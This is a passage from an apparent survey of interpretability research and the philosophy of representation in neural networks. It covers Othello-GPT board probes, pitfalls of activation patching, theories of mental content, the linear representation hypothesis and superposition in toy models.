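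The linear probe failed for the same reason as in the earlier example of two entries that either match or don't. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so finding its colour requires combining two facts in a way that a linear probe cannot. The nonlinear probe found real information about the board, but it did part of the computation itself by combining those facts.

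The new labels made the edits much simpler. Instead of gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They also tried erasing discs. These are the average numbers of errors:

| Edit | Changing a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
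| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

By Harding's standards, this is good evidence of information and use, because the predictions changed to match the edited board rather than just getting worse. Misrepresentation is harder to test, because there are few mistakes to correct in a model that errs 0.01% of the time. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be better for this test, since it made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

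#### How far the board model holds

Nanda and colleagues found that the usual account of OthelloGPT is incomplete. On that account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal predictions sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, a shortcut that ignores most of the board may be enough. But editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses it alongside such shortcuts.

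*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the experiment to models trained on several versions of the game with different rules. A probe trained on the ordinary game could edit the board in a variant about as well as the variant's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The models seem to reuse much of their board representation across games.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a different kind of test. It further trained models that play Othello on small sets of randomly generated outputs. A model that relied on the board when learning something new should extend what it learned in a way that respects the board, for instance by treating two games that reach the same position alike. The models did this poorly, although they produced legal moves nearly 100% of the time. Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves, but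 such a model may not use the board for anything else.

### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change the output as predicted even when the patched direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on anything later. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for both prompts. Let the activation be (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Patching the whole activation from A into B changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

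Now patch along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The readings along d are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × d = (1, 1) to B's activation:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The direction seems to carry the difference between the prompts, but that difference comes from a coordinate with no effect on the output, and intervening along the direction converts it into activity in a coordinate that is normally dormant.

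This can happen in real models. Given a text like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". In a model doing this task, distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the answer. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging information. They don't think the method is useless, because the search also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of how the model used it.

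One reply is that the two coordinates may belong to a real mechanism whose parts usually cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such a mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that other researchers also dispute that the pathway in one of these cases is dormant.

A more practical reply is to compare every partial patch with a patch of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the resulting changes in the output sum, to a first approximation, to the change from patching everything at once. In the example, the other diagonal is (1, −1)/√2. Patching along it changes B's activation to (0, −1) and moves the output the opposite way. The two effects cancel, as they must if patching the whole does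 nothing.

Learned directions often fail this comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the difference between a small model's scores for two answers on a task about film reviews. Patching a single learned direction in the model's final activation moved this difference three times as far as patching the entire activation. The usual training objective rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that the search aimed to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Outperforming the whole activation is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

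### Activations outside the normal range

The activation (0, 1) in the example resembles neither of the activations that produced it. Steering can also produce an unusual activation if the researcher adds too large a multiple of a direction. An edit may then reveal how the network responds to states it never reaches by itself, which is weak evidence about what it normally does. Patching reduces this risk because each patched value comes from a real run, but combining part of one activation with the rest of another can still produce an unusual one.

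This objection is serious when an edit merely disrupts the output, since many kinds of damage could do that, but it is weaker when the edit has a specific effect that the researcher predicted. Othello-GPT's impossible boards were outside its training by design, yet the edits produced almost exactly the legal moves for each one. Random damage would be very unlikely to do this. Harding's comparison with random edits of the same size tests this reply. If the random edits change the output just as much and in the same way, the chosen direction is not special.

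### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

Some researchers use patching to locate a fact in a language model, then support their conclusion by changing the weights there so that the model gives a different answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that the location was right. Such an edit leaves open whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether that component had to be changed, and whether another would have been a better choice.

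Makelov and colleagues discuss a common type of edit that works even on weights that do not seem to contain the fact. They explain this with the same mathematics as the dormant pathway. The edit makes a small change to a single weight matrix, which is nearly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can create a new route to the desired answer wherever the model stored the old answer.

The objection shows that changing a model's answer by editing a layer does not prove that the model was using information stored there, but it does not refute the claim that representation requires use. A successful edit shows only that later layers respond to the edited layer. To show that the model was already using a fact stored there, a researcher has to disturb the original information and check whether the original answer gets worse. Even this test can miss real use, because backup components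 can compensate for the disturbance.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to map activations onto an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible output each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

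The first assumption means that every activation identifies the input that caused it, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign to each activation whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. The second means that after a swap, the map can always send the result to some activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map alone is then enough to produce a perfect score on the swap test, so the score is no longer evidence about the network.

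The problem also appeared in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used a small neural network as the map and tried to match language models from the Pythia family to an algorithm for the task about who received the mango. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, almost perfectly at every stage of training, including long before it could do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained.

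Restricting the maps to rotations would block the proof, and the results for Pythia make this restriction look sensible. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify it in principle. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they too may learn part of the task. Linear maps would also miss anything the network encodes in a curved shape.

A better restriction is to require the map to generalise. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Testing on new sentences with the same names had not revealed this problem. So a researcher should fit the map on some inputs and accept it only if swaps also succeed on inputs that differ in ways irrelevant to the algorithm. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights. A map that passes both tests can't simply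 be a list of the right answers, whether or not it is linear.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the proof along similar lines. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense under any map that supports the right interventions, however contrived. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. Researchers see only a sample of what a network does, and a good explanation should also predict what it will do with new inputs. For example, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell "up" from "down".

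The same standard helps identify errors. Suppose that a network follows the two-step algorithm except for one pair of objects that it wrongly treats as matching. A more complicated algorithm that included this mistake would fit the network perfectly, and judged against that algorithm, the network would have made no error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation if it predicts more about new cases. A researcher can say that the network misrepresented the pair only by preferring the simpler algorithm.

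## Theories of what an internal state is about, and the sceptics' case

Suppose a network has learned to predict whether two neighbouring patches of a photograph belong to the same object. One of its units computes e = max(0, b₁ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the brightness of the left and right patches on a scale from 0 to 1. A white cup (0.9) in front of a dark wall (0.2) gives e = 0.7, and the network outputs "different objects". In the training photographs, brightness nearly always changed sharply at the boundaries between objects.

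A probe could decode "there is an edge in the image" from this unit about as well as "there is a boundary between objects". Interventions don't distinguish the two either. Raising e makes the network output "different objects", as expected whether the unit stands for an edge or a boundary. Baker and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one.

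The difference matters when an edge is not a boundary between objects. A white stripe painted on a dark table also gives e = 0.7, and the network wrongly outputs "different objects". If the unit stands for a boundary, it has misrepresented the table, but if it stands for an edge, it is correct and the error comes from how the later layers use it.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the problem of what determines a state's content the "content question" and says it has no agreed answer. Shea rejects the simple answer that a state is about whatever it correlates with most strongly. The strongest correlation is usually with something close by, such as another state in the same brain, and an animal may rely on a weak sign of a predator because missing one would be fatal. Another simple answer is that a state represents a list of alternatives, such as "an edge or a boundary",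 but if the list includes everything that ever activates the state, the state can never be wrong.

### Content from function

A rock in the sun carries information about the temperature, and so does a thermometer. *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, a 2025 paper, considers a natural way to distinguish them, which is that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. *Teleosemantics* builds on this idea by holding that a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected the state to do.

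As Shea describes their theories, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain what a state is about by looking at the part of the system that uses it. Honeybees watch the dances of returning bees and fly off to find nectar. Their flight succeeds only if the nectar is where the dance indicates, so the dance is about the nectar's location. In the example network, the later layers use the unit, and the answer "different objects" is right only if there is a boundary. The unit therefore represents a boundary, and it misrepresents when it responds to the painted stripe.

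In Karen Neander's version, what a state represents depends instead on what normally produces it. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection kept those cells because they helped toads catch flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains that, on Neander's account, the cells represent small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, the unit represents an edge, so its response to the stripe is correct.

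Both versions need something in a network's history to play the part of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies, since it keeps the weights that reduce error. They see no reason why it should matter that biological mutations are random and changes to weights are not. It is harder to say what training selected a language model's states to do. Harding points out that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, should count as well.

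Relying on history also has the odd consequence that a network whose weights matched the trained network's by chance would represent nothing, because its states would have no function, even though it would behave identically. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that having a function isn't enough to make something a representation. Evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along, but few people would say that the intestines represent food, or that they misrepresent a swallowed coin as food.

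Shea's own account requires a system to have a function, meaning a task it performs reliably because evolution or learning has favoured doing so. The system's internal states must also stand in relations to the world that it can exploit. A state's content is the relation that directly explains how the system succeeds at the task. The example unit helps the network because it correlates with boundaries. Its correlation with edges helps only because edges usually mark boundaries, so on Shea's account, its content seems to be "boundary".

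### Content from structure

According to *structural* accounts, internal states represent things through relations among the states that mirror relations among the things. A map represents a city in a similar way, partly because distances between its marks match distances between places.

*Representation in large language models* describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired names and codes at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations between colours, the model scored 36%.

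The model had apparently learned how colours relate to each other and could apply this to a new set of codes. The experiment tested the model's answers rather than its activations, but Goldstein and Levinstein cite other work which found that the vectors for colour words in text-only models partly match how similar people judge the colours to be.

The rotated test also shows the main weakness of structural accounts. The same pattern of relations fitted the true colours and the rotated ones equally well, so the pattern alone can't determine which colour a state is about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and suggest combining structure with other conditions.

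In the example network, a structural account has to consider a whole layer of units, one for each pair of neighbouring patches, because a single unit has no structure to compare with anything. The layer's structure matches the layout of edges in the photograph. In most photographs it also matches the outlines of objects, but where there is a painted stripe it matches only the edges. The account therefore slightly favours "edge".

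### Content from causal role

A state's content may instead depend on its role in a computation. Geiger and colleagues apply this idea to their algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects. One of its variables records whether the second pair matches. If the inputs stand for two faces and the output means "yes" or "no", then the variable means "these two faces have the same expression" because of its place between them. Any part of the network that plays the variable's role has the same content.

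This works well when the inputs and outputs suggest the same content, but the unit's do not. It subtracts one brightness from another, which suggests "edge", but leads to the answer "different objects", which suggests "boundary". An algorithm with a variable for edges predicts every answer the network gives, including the wrong one about the table. To say that the unit misrepresents the stripe, a researcher would have to prefer an algorithm with a variable for boundaries, even though it predicts the network's answers less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest this preference could be justified if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

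The accounts thus disagree about a unit whose formula, training and effects are all known:

| Account | What determines the content | Verdict on the unit | Is it wrong about the stripe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, judged by use | what must be so for the later layers to succeed | boundary | yes |
| Function, judged by cause | what training selected the unit to respond to | edge | no |
| Shea's combination | the relation that directly explains success | boundary | yes |
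| Structure | the layout that the whole layer mirrors | edge, weakly | no |
| Causal role | the variable in the best-fitting algorithm | edge | no |

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would reject all five verdicts. They think that a state represents something only if the system itself could discover that the state was wrong. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move, and can notice that it doesn't. Their example of a system that can't notice its mistake is a network that classifies faces by age and labels a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". They argue that nothing has gone wrong from the network's own perspective, because it detected wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. They direct this argument at networks that process each input in a single pass. The argument is weaker against a language model, which reads its own earlier output and sometimes corrects it.

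### Misrepresentation and tasks

Harding's criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) draw partly on Shea's account. Correct representations are supposed to explain why a system succeeds and incorrect ones why it fails, and researchers often want to explain a language model's failures. In a forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one participant complains that most interpretability research doesn't deal with misrepresentation.

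*Representation in large language models* denies that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. Accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. One driver can use a map of Toronto to reach the right place every time, while another who always holds the same map the wrong way round reliably gets lost. A map that is accurate only for the highways works perfectly for someone who stays on them.

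These examples show that misrepresentation and failure can each occur without the other. Harding partly accepts this, since on Harding's account misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. The examples don't show that something could be a representation without being able to misrepresent. The highway map clearly can misrepresent, because it is wrong about most of the city. The objection works against using failure as the test for misrepresentation. The painted stripe suggests why that test is unreliable, since the network's answer is wrong whether the error is in the unit or in the later layers.

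The two papers also disagree about whether what a state represents depends on the task. For Harding, a state represents a property relative to a task that the researcher specifies. The unit could represent boundaries when the task is separating objects and edges when the task is sharpening a blurred picture. *Representation in large language models* objects that this loses much of what makes representations useful in explanations. A map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to one shopping centre. The paper therefore ties representation to a system's reliable behaviour towards the thing represented, whatever the task. By that standard, the unit looks more like an edge detector, since a little paint is enough to break its link with boundaries.

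The evidence from language models supports Harding's caution. Models like Othello-GPT may use the board only to predict moves, so saying simply that they represent it would lead readers to expect too much of them. *Representation in large language models* grants that making representation relative to a task is not a serious fault for Harding's purposes. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because a researcher can start with one task and then check how many others the state serves.

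### Whether content does any work

Some philosophers doubt that the question about edges and boundaries needs an answer. William Ramsey argues that researchers now call any internal state that affects behaviour a representation, which he considers "an utterly vacuous outlook". He demands that they show what a state does as a representation, beyond being a link in a chain of causes.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya illustrate the worry with a row of dominoes. The fall of the second domino reliably indicates that the first has fallen, and it makes the third fall. It therefore carries information that affects what happens next, but there is no need to say that it represents the first domino to the third. The unit in the example network is much the same. A difference in brightness makes e positive, a positive e leads to the answer "different objects", and this explanation seems complete without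 mentioning what e is about.

Ramsey's objection is strongest against simple detectors like this one. It is weaker where a system uses an internal model in place of the thing itself, as a traveller uses a map, and Ramsey accepts that such models can be real representations. Othello-GPT's internal board is a better candidate for such a model than the unit is. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match edits to single squares, which is hard to explain briefly without saying that its internal states stand for squares.

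Frances Egan accepts that talk of content is useful but denies that it belongs to the core of a scientific theory. In her view, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. The mechanism would compute the same function in any surroundings. For example, the unit would still compute max(0, b₁ − b₂) if it received sound levels instead of brightness. "Edge" and "boundary" are an explanatory *gloss* that researchers add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain, and they may choose a different gloss for a different purpose.

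The usual defence of content is that explanations would be much poorer without it. *Representation in large language models* borrows an example from Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all the routes it takes. A purely physical explanation would differ for every route. A similar argument applies to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network and can calculate its output for any input, yet still don't understand why it behaves as it does.

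This is a good reason to keep the notion of content, which Egan doesn't propose to abandon. The remaining disagreement is whether a state has one correct content regardless of what researchers want to explain. The table above gives Egan some support, because philosophers would still disagree about what the unit represents even though nothing about it is hidden. Someone who believes in a correct answer can reply that only some relations between the unit and the world explain the network's success, and that this is a fact about the network rather than about the researcher. But that reply works only once everyone has agreed which success needs explaining.

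Baker and colleagues take a similar position for scientific purposes, and see little point in asking which internal states are *really* representations. One can still ask whether a system has the structure that a theory attributes to it.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Another group of sceptics accepts that people and perhaps machines have beliefs, but doesn't look for them in particular internal states. Donald Davidson holds that having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of making choices that an interpreter can explain by attributing them. Daniel Dennett holds that someone has a belief if attributing it is part of a successful way of predicting what they will do. Shea gives the example of arranging to meet a colleague at a café in Canberra at ten o'clock one morning in three months' time. Knowing what the colleague believes and wants makes it easy to predict that they will be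 there, while tracking their neurons until then would be impossible in practice. Dennett regards the patterns in behaviour that allow such predictions as real whether or not anyone notices them.

If Dennett's account is right, a probe can't find a model's belief the way it finds a signal for "plural". An internal state might cause the behaviour that makes up the belief, but a probe reading that conflicted with everything the model said and did would not show what it believed. Shea thinks this account may well be right for beliefs. But he argues that when there is good evidence of internal states that carry content and interact to produce behaviour, those states can explain more than the pattern of behaviour alone.

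Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief requires internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations. Whether models have the dispositions depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also sets a higher standard for beliefs than for other representations. An internal state that encodes what a model takes to be true should be accurate, and the model should use it in producing its output. It should also be coherent across related statements and work the same way across subjects, which a signal for "plural" doesn't need to do.

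### Words and the things they refer to

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't connect words to the world, however well it handles words. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages two people exchange. Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never encountered anything on land, so Bender and Koller think it could not understand what a catapult is or say anything useful about one.

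Goldstein and Levinstein offer several replies. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model's weights, so there is a causal connection, though a long one. A direct connection may not be necessary. A barometer can represent a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both. A capable enough octopus might also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now process images as well as text, so an objection based on a lack of sensory input doesn't apply to them. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about whether the octopus represents the catapult.

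Appealing to a long causal chain doesn't settle what an activation is about, because the chain contains the word "cat" and people's habits of using it as well as cats themselves. An activation that goes with all of these might be about the animal or about the way people write about it. This is the same problem as that of the edge and the boundary. It also affects systems with cameras, since the example network received photographs and its unit was still ambiguous.

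Some philosophers try to explain what an internal state is about by appealing to function. According to Harding, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that a state's role inside a model can't determine what it refers to, and argue that the model must perform a task that involves the world. They think that training after next-token prediction encourages models to perform such tasks. For example, if people reward a model's answers for being true about cats, those answers depend on cats and not only on text.

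Whatever the answer, the objection does not affect many claims about language models. For example, whether the subject of a sentence is plural is a fact about the text, and text is what the model receives. Harding considers only properties of this kind, and specifies the task in advance, to avoid the problem of reference.

### What an experiment could decide

Experiments can rule out some contents. To find out whether the unit responds to edges or boundaries, a researcher could show the network painted stripes, which are edges without boundaries, and white cups in front of white walls, which are boundaries without edges. The unit would respond to the stripes and not to the cups. This would show what activates the unit, but someone who thinks it represents boundaries could say its response is wrong in both cases.

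Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard shapes that moved like worms just as they hunted real worms, which suggests that frogs detect prey by its general shape and movement. Researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the strike, but they still disagree about whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object".

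A complete description of a network's causes already predicts the result of every intervention, so no experiment on the network could refute it in favour of a description that mentions content. Further training would not change this, because the same kind of description covers how the weights change. An experiment could, however, compare short descriptions. One group of researchers could learn only what the network's states are supposed to be about, while another received an equally long summary of causes that mentions nothing outside the network. Both groups would then predict the network's behaviour on new kinds of input. If the first group did better, that would meet Ramsey's demand by showing that content helps explain the behaviour. It would not refute Egan, who expects a good gloss to be useful.

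## The view that concepts are directions in activation space

Two researchers can disagree about whether a state stands for an edge or a boundary and still agree about the form it takes. The most popular view of that form, at least for language models, is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that networks encode concepts as directions that add together. For an activation h, this means

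h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed vector for one concept, each x is the strength of that concept in the current input, and b is a constant. Working out the strengths can take many nonlinear layers. Only the step from the strengths to the activation has to be linear.

Researchers who rely on the hypothesis usually also expect to recover each concept's strength with a dot product, as a linear probe does, and to change one concept without disturbing the rest by adding a multiple of its vector. Neither follows from the sum alone. In the example of "plural" and "past tense", each concept's vector worked for both reading and steering only because the two directions were at right angles.

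### Reasons to expect directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that directions are the natural format for neural networks because networks consist mostly of linear operations. A neuron's output increases with how closely its input matches its weights. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept with one dot product, which it could not do if the concept were represented nonlinearly. Directions may also help a network generalise. A layer that has learned to respond to the "plural" direction will respond in the same way to plural subjects that never occurred in training.

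The argument about reading in one step is stronger for a transformer, because many components read the same residual stream. One attention layer may use whether the subject is singular or plural to carry that information to the verb, while a later MLP neuron uses it to raise the score of "are". All of these components begin by applying a linear map to the stream, so each can read a direction without its own decoding procedure. This is a good reason to expect directions for concepts that many components use, but a weaker one when only one later component reads the concept, since training could fit that component to almost any format.

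Elhage and colleagues accept that a network can store and retrieve information nonlinearly if it uses several layers. They expect this to be inefficient in general, but describe that expectation as an intuition.

### From word pairs to steering vectors

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states the hypothesis precisely enough to prove theorems about it. The paper defines a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, and specifies it by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

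A model's score for a possible next word is the dot product of the final activation, h, with that word's learned vector. Suppose that the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman", and likewise for every other such pair. Call that shared direction g. Because the model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores,

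log(P(queen)/P(king)) = h·(vector for "queen" − vector for "king") = α(h·g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So g works as a probe for gender, although nobody trained it as one. Unlike a trained probe, it ignores properties that are merely correlated with gender, because the words in each pair differ only in gender.

Steering for gender requires a vector s that changes the gender reading without changing the readings for any separable concepts. This vector may differ from g, the reading vector for gender. Suppose that g = (1, 0) and the reading vector for French is (1, 1). Adding g to an activation raises both readings by 1, so the model becomes more likely to write "reine" as well as "queen". Adding s = (1, −1) also raises the gender reading by 1, but it leaves the French reading unchanged because 1 − 1 = 0.

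Park and colleagues linked the two kinds of vector by changing how one measures angles. Training doesn't determine the angles between word vectors, because stretching all of them and adjusting the activations to compensate leaves every probability the same. They therefore chose a measure, the *causal inner product*, under which separable concepts are at right angles, and proved that it converts each reading vector into the matching steering vector. To estimate it, they assumed that knowing whether a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says nothing about its gender. This led to a simple recipe:

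s = C⁻¹g

where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. Other choices would also meet their conditions, and they say that they have no principle for picking one.

They tested these ideas on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, including verb endings, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each concept, they estimated the direction from all but one of the word pairs and checked whether the remaining pair lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction for French versus Spanish, calculated only from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the direction for gender did not. They also steered the model's continuation of "Long live the". As they added more of the gender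 vector, "queen" rose from fourth to first among the most likely next words, and "king" fell out of the top five.

Park and colleagues also reported that most separable concepts were nearly at right angles under their measure. That finding is weaker than the others, because *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a forum post, challenges their conclusion from it, and later work found that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions. The objection doesn't explain why word pairs line up or why steering makes "queen" more likely.

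Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. No word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others extended the definitions to such concepts and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them.

The difference between reading and steering vectors is easy to overlook, because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that researchers mix up. In one of their examples, a well-known study of how chat models refuse harmful requests, researchers added a vector to activations and, separately, removed their component along the same vector. The vector's length affects only the first operation. Both operations worked, but Yao and colleagues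 point out that they rest on different assumptions about what the "refusal direction" is.

### Which parts of the hypothesis have good support

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They complain that few of these papers say what would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

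The claim that networks represent *all* features as directions is testable, and it appears to be false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A great deal of evidence supports the weaker claim that *some* features are directions. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness, often in several models. But the weaker claim is almost impossible to refute, because finding features that are not directions doesn't contradict it.

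Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how a researcher defines it. In Othello-GPT, linear probes could not read whether a disc was black or white, but they could read whether it was "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify one model, layer, feature and set of inputs for every claim, along with how much error is acceptable. They also want researchers to say whether they mean that a linear map can read the feature or that the model uses it.

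The proofs and the experiments mostly concern different layers. Park and colleagues' theorems apply to the final activation, just before the model scores the words. Other theoretical work, which derives linear structure from the way models convert scores to probabilities and learn from their errors, also covers only that layer. Yet experiments usually find the clearest directions near the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and flattery worked best at layer 15. Nobody has fully explained why. Papers sometimes cite the theorems to support a direction in a middle layer, which is a mistake because the theorems don't cover that layer, although the direction may be real.

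One study in the survey found that a linear map could take a model's representation of a country to its capital, but not that of a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to exist for pairs that occur together often in the training text. This correlation, which has not yet been shown to be causal, fits Korchinski and colleagues' derivation of word arithmetic from the statistics of which words appear near each other.

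### More features than dimensions

A space with 2,880 dimensions has at most 2,880 directions at right angles to one another. A model that can write about law, chemistry and football in dozens of languages presumably represents far more concepts than that. Concepts also appear to share individual neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

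Elhage and colleagues explain both observations by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A *feature* is a candidate basic unit of representation. They found the term hard to define and provisionally settled on any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

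w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, and the difference is *interference*. Since it is negative, a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero removes it completely. The method fails when more features are on:

| Features on, at strength 1 | Activation | Three readings | After the cut at zero |
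|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are on, the reading for each is half its true strength. Doubling every reading would correct this case, but the reading for a feature that is on alone would then be 2 instead of 1. When all three features are on, the activation is the same as when none are.

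Superposition is therefore useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is off for most inputs. If each of the three features is on independently for 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature on have two or more on. If each is on for half of inputs, that share rises to 57%. Most concepts in language are sparse. For example, few sentences mention Korean history or web requests.

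The example also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. If the two coordinates are neurons, the first has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three.

To see whether training would produce such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

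The columns of W are the feature directions. Training minimised the squared errors (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², weighted by each feature's importance. In a network with five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of the directions depended on sparsity, which is how often the features were off. When the features were always on, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

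Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 gives each neighbour a reading of about 0.3. A cut at zero doesn't remove this positive interference, but a negative b can push small readings below zero so that the cut removes them. Networks without the cut never used superposition, because interference then always adds more error than representing an extra feature removes. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, and features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other, where neither caused errors in the other's reading.

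*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses nearly the same network, with all features equally important, and describes an intermediate state in which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out. These experiments show that superposition occurs in networks trained on artificial features. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the regular shapes may well occur only in small networks.

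### How many features fit

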